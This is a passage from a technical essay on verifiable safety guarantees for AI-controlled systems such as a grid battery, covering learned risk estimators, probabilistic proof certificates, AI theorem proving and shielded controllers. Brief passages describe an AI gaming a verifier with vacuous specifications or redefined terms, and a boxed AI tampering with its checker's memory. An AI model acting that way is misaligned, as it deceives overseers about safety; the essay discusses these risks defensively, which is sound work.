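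That proviso is easy to meet in theory, but an estimate from a finite number of draws can still be badly wrong. About half of the battery's 0.21% risk comes from rise probabilities below 0.75, though there is only a 14% chance that the true value is that low. If the network draws those values extremely rarely, a run of ordinary length may include none of them, and the risk estimate will look stable but be far too low. Dalrymple nevertheless asked only that objective (b) give correct results in the limit.

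A user can test the estimator on simulated logs for which the true rise probability is known. Its 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. This test catches an overconfident network, but a network that ignored the log and always returned the prior would pass. The user should therefore also compare individual answers with those of a slow, trusted method. *Learning to solve Bayesian inverse problems* (2023) did this on three examples and found that its network's posteriors agreed with Markov chain Monte Carlo. For the battery, the user can compare the network's interval with the exact one, 0.71 to 0.87. Neither test can show that the real battery's bad hours come in clusters, because the simulated logs come from the same world model.

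### How coherent frontier models have become

Freedman and Toni (2025) found in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that the models of the time could not represent beliefs as coherent probabilities. In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested the coherence of 15 models' probabilities for the next day's returns, using 100 combinations of a share and a date. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on questions that linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold. Nearly everything in a grid is linked, so a chatbot's answers about one may also be incoherent.

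*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on the law of total probability. One kind of question gave a model the track records of several news sources and their reports on whether a factory would close. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of closure, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was or wasn't careful. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability that the source was or wasn't careful. The average difference was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the hardest questions, which described the evidence in words and required several claims to be true together, Claude Haiku 5.5's average difference was equivalent to about 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

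The strongest models are therefore close to coherent on small problems, without being trained for it. But each of Potash's questions involved only two or three cases, and the correct answers to the direct questions all lay between 10% and 90%. An error of 1.5 percentage points would be harmless in that range, but it is 15 times the total risk allowed for the battery.

Some of the incoherence also persists when the question is reworded. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging answers across several wordings would reduce them, whereas many of Gemini's kept the same sign. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro made one mistake that would matter a great deal in a controller. When asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly, it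 answered 67%, which is the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer was 60.5%, which the model could have reached by combining its answers to the component questions, all of which were correct.

Within every model, answers with large gaps also tended to be further from the truth. So the gap gives users another way to notice a bad estimator without knowing the right answer. They can't tell from the gap which of the two conflicting answers to trust, since that varied between models.

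Some evidence suggests that explicit constraints help. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports extracting coherent probabilities from models' internal representations by imposing the rules of probability on them. Some of the information may already be in those representations and get lost when the model writes its answer. If so, it would have been sensible for the award-holder to try fine-tuning for coherence.

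### Bengio's case for estimates and the case for proofs

Bengio's argument for learned inference starts from the fact that nobody knows which model of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the candidate models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If their predictions were averaged, the other members could outweigh the one who correctly predicts harm. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe but might block nearly every action. As a compromise, the paper proposes finding the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and using that theory's prediction as the bound.

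Suppose the candidate values for the battery's rise probability are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, all equally likely beforehand. After the 100-hour log, their posterior probabilities are 26%, 53% and 21%, and the corresponding risks of running empty are 0.40%, 0.097% and 0.017%. The product of posterior probability and risk is highest for 0.75, so the bound is 0.40% and the verifier rejects the battery. Bengio and his co-authors proved that, with enough independent observations, a bound chosen this way is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, so the bound can't be relied on if the real rise probability is, for example, 0.65.

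This approach also requires trust in the network that estimates the posterior, whereas a proof checker can verify work from an untrusted system. Bengio has tried to justify that trust in his later work at LawZero, a non-profit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second network, the Explainer, performs amortised inference by suggesting hidden facts that could bear on the answer, and the Predictor can then average over them. The exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective.

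Training must never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so that the Predictor has no direct incentive to understate the risk of a plan. Under the safety theorem, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that both are small but doesn't measure either. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, and the accuracy claims hold only in the limit. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late.

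The case for sound proofs is strongest when another system searches for policies whose estimated risk is low enough to pass. Suppose the search tries 1,000 policies that each have a true risk of 0.11%, and the engineers simulate a million days for each. The chance that at least one appears to meet the 0.1% limit by luck is about 69%. Fresh simulations of that policy would probably expose the error, but a learned estimator that consistently understates the risk of certain policies would repeat its error. A strong search would tend to find exactly those policies, whereas a sound proof could not understate their risk.

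But such a proof may be infeasible for a large model, and it would still depend on its assumptions. For example, engineers could prove that the battery meets its limit whenever the rise probability is at least 0.80, but given the 100-hour log, the chance that this assumption holds is only about 46%.

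## Producing safety proofs that a small program can check

Objective (c) is to prove claims about how a system will behave, for example, that the battery, starting at level 5, has at most a 0.1% probability of running empty within 24 hours. Dalrymple gave these claims a general form: if condition A holds at one time, the probability that B holds at a later time lies within a stated range. As in the gatekeeper workflow, an AI system proposes a certificate, and a small program accepts it or returns a counterexample.

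### A proof for the battery

The exact calculation followed all eleven levels hour by hour. A certificate can replace it with a function V that gives each level a danger score. The score is never negative and is 1 when the battery is empty. From any other level, the average score an hour later must be no higher than the score now. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching 1 is at most 0.001, because a higher probability would raise the average above 0.001. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) relies on the theorem that the starting score is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the bad state.

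Suppose the AI system first proposes V(x) = (1/5)^x, where x is the level. The starting score would be (1/5)^5, or 0.032%, which can't be a correct bound because the exact risk is 0.0972%. For each level, the checker compares the score with the average score one hour later. At level 1 the score is 0.2, but the average an hour later is higher, at 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.232, so the checker rejects the certificate and returns level 1 as a counterexample.

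The AI system tries V(x) = (1/4)^x. Below full charge, the average score an hour later is:

0.8 × (1/4)^(x+1) + 0.2 × (1/4)^(x−1) = (0.2 + 0.8) × (1/4)^x = (1/4)^x

This equals the present score, so the condition holds at levels 1 to 9. At level 10, a good hour leaves the battery at level 10, so the average is 0.8 × V(10) + 0.2 × V(9), which is 1.6 times V(10). The checker rejects this certificate too and returns level 10.

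On the third attempt, the AI system allows the score to rise by a small slack c each hour. The rise at level 10 is 0.6 × (1/4)^10, or about 0.00000057, so c can have that value. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the rule for this case: the risk within T steps is at most the starting score plus cT. For the battery, that is:

V(5) + 24c = 0.0977% + 0.0014% = about 0.0990%

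The bound is below 0.1%, and the checker accepts. The idea of adding slack is much older. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites work by Kushner from 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake from 2012.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives a short proof of the rule. At each hour, take the total of the score and the remaining slack, which is c times the number of hours left. This total starts at V(5) + 24c. Each hour, the score rises by at most c on average and the remaining slack falls by c, so the total doesn't rise on average. If the battery runs empty, the total is at least 1. The probability that the battery runs empty is therefore at most the starting total.

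The checker only has to make ten one-hour comparisons and compute a sum. It should use exact fractions for these, because ordinary computer arithmetic can't store 0.8 exactly. At level 10 the two sides are exactly equal, since c was set to the rise there, so a rounding error could change whether the check passes.

The certificate's bound holds for every starting level from 5 upwards, because higher levels have lower scores. It also holds if the probability of a rise varies from hour to hour, as long as it never drops below 0.8. Over a year, the certificate gives a bound of 0.60%, about a quarter more than the exact probability of 0.47%.

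But the proof relies on the 0.8 being accurate. If the true rise probability is 0.7, the matching function is (3/7)^x, and the same method gives a bound of about 1.6%, or 16 times the limit. (The exact risk is about 1.3%.) The original certificate would still pass, because the checker compares it only with the world model. The checker would also miss clustered bad hours unless the model recorded whether the previous hour was bad. If it did, the checker would find that the battery level rises only 40% of the time after a bad hour, and would reject the certificate.

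### Which guarantees the objective accepted

Dalrymple and colleagues rated verifiers from 0 to 10, levels that Dalrymple wrote as V0 to V10. V0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and V1 to V5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. Objectives (b) and (c) used V6 to V9.

| Level | Guarantee | What it could mean for the battery | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| V6 | The estimate would be right if the computation ran forever | Sample possible days, with no known limit on the error at any stopping point | Objective (b) |
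| V7 | As V6, with a deliberate search for the worst cases | Also search for the most damaging times at which someone might disconnect the charger | Accepted for objective (c) |
| V8 | A known limit on the error after a finite computation | Simulate five million days and state the margin | Accepted for objective (c) |
| V9 | An upper bound that is never too low in the world model | Check the score function | Accepted for objective (c), with a proof certificate |

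V10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues thought V9 was enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. They also wrote that strong guarantees require at least V8, so an award-holder could have met objective (c) at V7 without producing a strong guarantee by that standard.

At V9, Dalrymple listed eight kinds of certificate. The battery's score function belongs to the family of barrier certificates and supermartingales. A branch-and-bound certificate records how a search divided a problem into cases and settled each one. Others are proofs exported by logic solvers. He wanted one proof language to accept as many kinds as possible, so that an AI system could use any valid argument it found.

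### When nobody can write the function by hand

Twenty batteries have far too many combined states to check one by one. If each battery behaves as before, its score function still works, and the engineers can add the twenty scores. The checker then examines each battery separately and gets a bound of just under 2% on the probability that any of them runs empty. The bound holds even if the batteries share the same weather. But if they always rise and fall together, the exact risk is the same as for one battery, 0.0972%, and the bound is 20 times too high. If one battery charges another, the sum may not be a valid certificate at all. Somebody then has to find a function that accounts for the interactions, and a neural network is a flexible way to represent one.

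*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of this kind for systems without randomness. The certificates were Lyapunov functions, which work like a measure of energy. If the value always falls, the system must settle down. A network first learns to satisfy the conditions for a Lyapunov function at randomly chosen points. A solver then searches the whole region for a point where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the network trains again with that point included. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid everywhere in the region.

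In the two-variable example, the loop succeeded on the third round. Checking became harder as the networks grew. On the two widest regions, nearly all the networks with one hidden layer succeeded, but every network with two hidden layers ran out of time. A larger network can represent a more complicated score, but this is useful only if the solver can finish checking it.

The method has since worked on industrial-style problems. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 194 standard hardware verification problems. Its networks learned to compute a number that falls each time the circuit does something that any violation would have to repeat forever. Since the number can't fall forever, no violation is possible. For any time budget under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than ABC, an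 academic tool. The circuits are deterministic, so the proofs don't involve probabilities.

Random physical systems have been much harder to produce proofs for. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) includes a certificate for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a neural controller must keep upright despite random disturbances. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), the examples in that line of work were limited to two-dimensional systems, whose state can be described with two numbers.

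Kong and colleagues reached five dimensions with full guarantees. They divide the possible states into cells and calculate limits on the network's output, or score, that hold throughout each cell. Training continues until no cell can contain a violation. To guarantee that a system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 99.9%, the score in the unsafe region must be at least 1,000 times the highest score among the starting states. (In the battery proof it was 1,024 times.) A separate checker could repeat the calculation cell by cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten divisions per variable, five variables give 100,000 cells and twenty give 10²⁰. Kong and colleagues use fewer cells by splitting only the worst ones and merging others, but five dimensions was still about the practical limit.

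For systems with at least ten dimensions, they check sampled states instead. This shows, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, where nothing is guaranteed. That is closer to V8 than to V9, and the exception can matter. The battery's function (1/4)^x failed only at full charge, but someone who ignored that failure would conclude that the risk stays below 0.1% over any period, when it is 0.47% over a year.

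Language models offer another way to find the functions. *BarrierBench* (2025) tested them on proposing barrier certificates for 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a controller. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose certificates for 105 problems, including high-dimensional ones. Its system sends each condition either to a solver or to an AI agent that writes a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In a test on 81 fixed certificates, it verified 22 that the solver alone had left unresolved. This is direct evidence that AI proof-writing can help with control problems, but the tasks concern stability and whether a system can ever leave a safe region, not the probability of failure.

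### What AI systems can now prove

Most of the evidence on AI theorem proving comes from Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning system, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published the work in November 2025. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) cites DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 system that used reinforcement learning to break theorems into smaller goals. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the Aristotle system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Two other systems proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates.

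PutnamBench, a collection of 672 formalised problems from past competitions, is now too easy to separate the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard from 30 September 2026 on which several provers had solved every problem. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports one of these complete scores, achieved with Claude Opus 5 at an average cost of $4.72 per problem. Lwin works at Astrio Labs, which developed the framework.

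*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Mathematicians wrote Lean statements of 341 results from 24 advanced textbooks and courses. The AI systems received each statement with its ordinary written proof, and had to produce a Lean proof along with any definitions and lemmas it needed that were missing from Lean's main library. With up to $200 to spend on each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 281. Fifty-nine tasks were not solved by any of the nine models tested.

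In the same experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse without the checker's feedback. On 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, it solved 71% when it could use the tools and revise its work, but only 2.6% when it had to answer once without them. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, it solved 43 or 44 with all the tools, but only four when Arnal and colleagues removed just the two that ran its Lean code. These results support the programme's choice of a loop that returns rejected proofs with an explanation.

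The results for verified software are also strong when someone else supplies the specification. DafnyBench consists of programs that lack the hints a verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's score rose from about 68% in the original test to about 89% in a later one. Writing a whole program and its proof from a formal specification was harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the pass rate for Lean on a benchmark of more than 12,000 such problems was only 27% when the benchmark was released.

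VeriSoftBench uses properties from real repositories, such as compilers and circuit libraries. Lwin tested general-purpose coding agents on 100 of its tasks. Without special proof tools, Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100, depending on the model and settings. Aristotle, a specialised prover, had a published score of 69, though its budget and access to context may have differed. Results also depended on the agent software, as GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least 93 tasks in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode.

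The count falls to between 82 and 89 for Claude Code and Codex if it includes only proofs that rely on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One reason is that some existing lemmas in the repositories depend on unproved placeholders. The benchmark's rules allow proofs to use these lemmas, but a safety case for a power grid shouldn't rely on them.

AI systems succeed far less often when they have to go all the way from a problem description to a working, verified program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their own system, VCG, did this in 7.8% of attempts at one set of programming problems. The best previously published figure was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, although the budgets differed.

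### From proof assistants to physical systems

There is good reason to expect some of this ability to carry over. Once somebody has proposed the score function, the battery proof needs only arithmetic with fractions and is much easier than anything in AutoformBench. The benchmark includes probability theory, and Arnal and colleagues found little evidence that models did better in some fields of mathematics than in others. A current frontier model could probably find and prove the battery's bound.

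With a larger system, nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to prove, whereas the textbook results in AutoformBench are known to be true and the models receive a proof in ordinary language. A new grid controller might be unsafe, or it might be safe for reasons that no simple score function captures, and the AI system could search for a long time without determining which.

A valid safety proof also needs a bound tight enough to meet the limit. With a suitable slack, (1/3)^x is a valid certificate for the battery, but its bound is 0.43%, more than four times the limit. The bound from (1/4)^x passes with only 1% of the limit to spare. Lean can check whether an AI system's proof is correct, but this check doesn't show whether a better function exists. A formula gives the best function for one battery. For a network of interacting batteries with a neural controller, finding the function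 is likely to be much harder than writing out the proof.

The amount of supporting mathematics is another obstacle. In GPT-6 Astra's accepted AutoformBench solutions, 94% of the proof code that was used was supporting definitions and lemmas. Across the benchmark, fewer models solved the tasks that needed longer solutions. A grid proof would need formal libraries for random physical processes and for neural networks, which is partly why the programme had a tooling strand.

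None of these benchmarks includes proving a probability bound on a random physical system under neural control, so the scores can't settle the matter. A better test would follow Dalrymple's criterion that application problems should come in several sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods. Researchers could give a frontier model networks of 1, 5, 20 and 100 interacting batteries, with a fixed budget for each, and compare its certified bounds with the risk found by simulation. Bounds that stayed close to the simulated risk at 20 batteries would be much better evidence than another perfect score on PutnamBench. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that existing neural methods would struggle with far fewer than 20 batteries.

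### Valid proofs that establish very little

A proof can be correct and still useless if the specification is trivially true. For example, the claim "the battery's level falls below 0 with probability at most 0.1%" is true whatever the rise probability, because the model has no levels below 0. The claim "if the battery starts at level 11, it never runs empty" is also true, because the battery can't start at that level. If an AI system were rewarded for accepted certificates and could influence the specification, it would have an incentive to make claims like these.

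Vempaty and colleagues measured something similar in AI-written software. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates it into Python. On a standard set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what the output should be. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a separately defined specification.

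Vempaty and colleagues do not blame the method, since its prompt never asked for such statements. The verifier still confirmed other properties, such as that the programs would finish running. The 99.1% verification rate does not measure how many programs are correct.

They found that a check can detect a missing reference in less than a hundredth of a second. However, the check rejects some meaningful specifications written directly into the program, and it accepts a named one even if it requires almost nothing. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification, called MaxCorrect, requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. VCG required every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

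Lahiri tried specifications on deliberately wrong outputs. Engineers could similarly ask the AI system to certify a battery that rises only 20% of the time. If it finds a valid proof, the specification is flawed. The test is easy to run, but it rules out only specifications that require almost nothing.

An AI system might also change the meaning of the claim without changing its wording. Lwin gives an example from Lean, where IsGreatest normally means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If a submission redefines IsGreatest to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but is much weaker. Arnal and colleagues guard against this with a program called Comparator, which checks that a submission proves the original statement, does not change the fixed definitions and uses only permitted axioms. They run it on a fresh copy of the task,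 so nothing else that the AI system altered can affect the result.

The checker could also be wrong. A small kernel makes this less likely, though a user can enlarge the trusted part without noticing. For example, Lean has a command called native_decide that settles a question by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. Lwin's framework rejects such proofs. Arnal and colleagues also check each successful proof with Nanoda, an independently written kernel, so a false proof would have to pass both checks.

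Even if two kernels are both correct, they still depend on the hardware that runs them, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. They suggest verifying sensors, memory and processors too, starting with simple devices. Hardware verification could matter a great deal for a boxed AI system that is strongly superhuman, because the system might find it easier to alter the checker's memory than to find a proof.

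## Training a controller that has a safe fallback

Objective (d) was to produce the controller that would run the battery or the grid. Dalrymple asked for general methods of training a specialised main policy and a more cautious backup, which would take over when the verifier couldn't show that the main policy was safe for a fixed period, such as the next 24 hours. The plan was to start from a frontier model and adapt it, for example by fine-tuning it or removing parts of the network, until the verifier could check the result.

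The battery controller from the earlier sections can serve as the backup. With it, the battery's level rises with probability 0.8 each hour, and the risk of running empty within 24 hours is 0.0972%, just under the limit of 0.1%. Suppose an ambitious policy earns more by selling more of the stored power, so that the level rises with probability only 0.6. On its own, this policy would run the battery empty on about 9% of days. The engineers want to use it as often as they can while keeping the risk within 0.1%.

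### Checking the controller while it runs

One of the three methods in the first thesis is runtime verification, which puts a fast verifier inside the controller. The verifier checks each action the main policy proposes, and the backup acts if the check fails. This avoids having to prove in advance that the main policy is safe in every possible situation, a proof that could take an exponential amount of computation.

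Dalrymple's source for this method is *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). The main controller proposes a command, and a second controller extends it into a plan meant to end somewhere safe. A decision module then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps following the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a checked plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision, but with the decision module all 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

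This design needs plans that remain safe forever. A car can stop at the roadside and aircraft can circle, but a power grid has no obvious equivalent, because switching everything off is the accident the controller should prevent. The plan must also be safe under every disturbance the world model allows. No plan for the battery is safe under all of them, since a long run of bad hours is always possible, so the engineers need a check based on probabilities.

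A natural rule is based on the worst level the battery could be at after the next hour. The ambitious policy may act only if, starting from that level, the backup's risk over the following 24 hours is at most 0.1%.

| Level now | Backup's 24-hour risk from this level | Backup's 24-hour risk from one level lower | Extra risk from one ambitious hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.097% | 0.39% | 0.073% |
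| 6 | 0.024% | 0.097% | 0.018% |
| 7 | 0.0062% | 0.024% | 0.0045% |
| 8 | 0.0017% | 0.0062% | 0.0011% |
| 9 | 0.0007% | 0.0017% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.0007% | below 0.0001% |

The rule permits the ambitious policy at level 6 or above. Whenever the battery falls to level 5, the backup takes over and usually brings it back to level 6, where the ambitious policy starts again. The battery might run empty each time it falls to level 5, so the check doesn't limit the risk for the whole day, even though every decision passes it.

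The score (1/4)^x from the safety proof gives the size of that chance. Under the backup, the average score doesn't change between levels 1 and 9. If p is the probability of reaching empty before level 6, then:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1/4)^6 = (1/4)^5

This gives p = 3/4095, or 0.073%. A new attempt can begin every two hours, and running empty from level 5 takes at least five hours, so up to ten attempts fit into 24 hours. Adding their probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.7%, seven times the limit. The exact risk is about 0.17%, because the battery rarely drops back to level 5 that often. This is still well over the limit, so the rule breaks the specification.

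### A risk budget for the whole day

The engineers can repair the rule by giving the controller an allowance of extra risk that doesn't refill. The risk with the backup alone is 0.0972% and the limit is 0.1%, so the allowance is 0.0028 percentage points. Each ambitious hour's added risk is the amount by which it raises the risk if the backup acts for the rest of the day. The last column of the table gives this amount at the start of the day. Before each ambitious hour, the controller subtracts the added risk from the allowance, and if too little is left, the backup acts instead.

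This works because the remaining budget plus the backup's risk, from the current battery level over the remaining hours, stays the same on average. An hour under the backup changes neither part on average, and an ambitious hour raises the risk on average by exactly the amount that the controller deducts from the budget. The total starts at 0.1% and is at least 100% if the battery runs empty, so the probability of running empty is at most 0.1%, whatever pattern of switching the controller follows.

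The risk budget is strict when the battery is low. Early in the day, it doesn't allow even one ambitious hour at level 6 or 7. It allows two at level 8 or about eleven at level 9, and at level 10 it would be more than enough for the whole day. An ambitious hour uses less of the budget as the day goes on, and at level 5 it uses none once fewer than five hours remain. Starting the day at level 6 would help much more, because the backup's risk would then be only 0.024%, leaving a budget 27 times as large.

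*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead gives each step its own risk limit and requires the limits to add up to no more than the total allowed risk. The main policy may act only if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup is within that step's limit. The theorem holds for any main policy, even an untrained or malicious one. However, the condition as stated doesn't count the risk from the backup's actions before the main policy first acts. For the battery, that risk is nearly the whole total, so the engineers should subtract it first.

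Dividing the remaining 0.0028% equally among 24 hours would keep the ambitious policy off for at least the first ten hours, even with a full battery. Goodall and Belardinelli also find equal shares too cautious in general. They prefer to carry a budget forward and deduct only the immediate risk at each step, because deducting all future risk each time would count the same risk repeatedly.

### Blocking unsafe actions during training

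Probabilistic shielding uses the verifier during training. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and much of the training time goes to actions that the verifier would later reject. A shield removes those actions from the choices, so the policy practises only actions it will be allowed to take.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, whose work Dalrymple cited, tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots. The shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. With the shield, training needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes and produced better policies with fewer violations. The calculation was feasible because the shield's model leaves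 out everything that affects only the reward, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

The battery example shows a weakness in comparing each action with the safest one. The ambitious policy doubles the chance of a fall from 0.2 to 0.4, so following it for one hour can at most double the risk. A shield that allowed up to twice the lowest risk would never block the ambitious policy, and the battery would run empty on 9% of days.

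More recent shields keep a budget for the whole run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy's input includes the safety information it needs, and the guarantee holds both during and after training. The method requires a finite number of states and a known model of the system's safety-relevant behaviour. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't require a known model, but its guarantees are approximate. It pairs each state with the expected cost that the controller may still incur. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects the budget under the worst of several possible models and switches to a safe policy when too little of the budget is left. For the battery, this could cover uncertainty about whether the rise probability is really 0.8.

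A shield makes most sense when the safety-relevant part of the system is small enough to analyse and training is expensive. Its main drawback is that it can prevent the policy from discovering good behaviour, especially if the shield is too cautious. It also has to stay in place after training, unless someone certifies the trained policy separately.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

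Counterexample-guided training is meant to produce a policy that needs no checker while it runs. As Abate and colleagues did with certificates, the developers retrain the policy on each failure the verifier finds, alongside the ordinary training data, until it finds no more. For the battery, the verifier might return a day on which the policy sold power at level 5 with 20 hours to go. After enough rounds, the policy should learn to sell only when the level is high enough for the time of day.

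This suits a controller that has to react very quickly or run on simple hardware, because all the heavy computation happens beforehand. But the verifier has to cover every situation in every round, and the loop may never end. Kong and colleagues say that verification after training is what limits the size of such systems, and their method trains the controller and its certificate together.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the difficulty arises even in a tiny system. A simulated agent, whose position is described by two numbers, had to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbed its movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that sometimes hit a wall, and the certification procedure found no guarantee for the complete route.

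Žikelić and colleagues then divided the task into shorter trips between rooms and trained a separate policy and certificate for each, which produced a certified route of three trips. The certified chances of success for individual trips included 75.1%, 72.3% and 57.7%. These chances multiply along a route, so three trips at 75% would give a guarantee of only 42%. The agent never touched a wall in the simulations shown, which suggests that the policies were much more reliable than the certified figures. However, a 42% guarantee would still be useless for a specification that allows failure once in 1,000 days.

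### How the strand would have shown success

Dalrymple planned to judge the machine-learning strand by whether a controller with verified limits on harm could beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience in simulation. Teams in the applications strand would have built the benchmarks, and ARIA would have chosen one area to start with, such as energy systems or autonomous aircraft.

Requiring a certificate only rules controllers out, so a certified controller can outperform the baseline only if the baseline's developers failed to find the best controller. The choice of baseline is therefore very important, because beating a badly tuned one would be weak evidence that controllers can be made safe without losing much performance.

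Still, a certified controller might outperform an uncertified one in practice. An uncertified controller usually learns the task and the safety rules from a single reward, so its developers have to guess how large the penalty for a violation should be. If the penalty is too small, the controller breaks the rules, and if it is too large, the controller becomes overly cautious. When a separate mechanism handles safety, the controller can be trained mainly for the task.

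### What certified controllers have achieved

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) comes close to passing a small version of this test. Its largest system is a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone whose state is ten numbers for position, velocity and orientation. The drone is meant to follow a vertical loop, but the top of the loop is half a metre above a ceiling that the drone must not cross. A good controller should therefore stay as close to the loop as the ceiling allows.

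A backup policy first learns to return the drone quickly to a small region around steady flight, where a simple controller is provably safe. The main policy then learns to fly the loop. A safety layer simulates the backup from the current state and changes the main policy's command only as much as needed for the backup to still be able to return the drone to that region. Nobody has to verify the whole backup policy, because the layer uses it only where the simulation shows that it works.

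| Controller | Formal guarantee | Typical position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | Yes | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Hand-designed backup | Yes | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Ordinary training, small penalty | No | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Ordinary training, large penalty | No | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training, penalty adjusted automatically | No | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

Each result covers 10,000 test episodes. The controller with the learned backup was both safer and more accurate than every uncertified controller. With the hand-designed backup, the guarantee did reduce accuracy, since that controller was less accurate than two of the uncertified ones. A better backup can recover the drone from more states, so the main policy is less restricted. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69.3% of the relevant states, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed one.

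Yun and colleagues also tested whether the safety layer has to be present during training. When they trained without it and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. No episode was safe when they trained with the layer and then removed it, because the policy had learned to rely on it. A developer who uses this method therefore can't remove the layer later to save computing time.

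The guarantee assumes that the drone's behaviour is fully known and not random, so a gust of wind could invalidate it. Dalrymple wanted probability bounds for uncertain systems. These are harder to prove, and the certified experiments on such systems are much smaller. Žikelić and colleagues' system had two dimensions, and Kong and colleagues reached five with full guarantees. A power grid also has far more dimensions than the quadrotor's ten, although the computation the method needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

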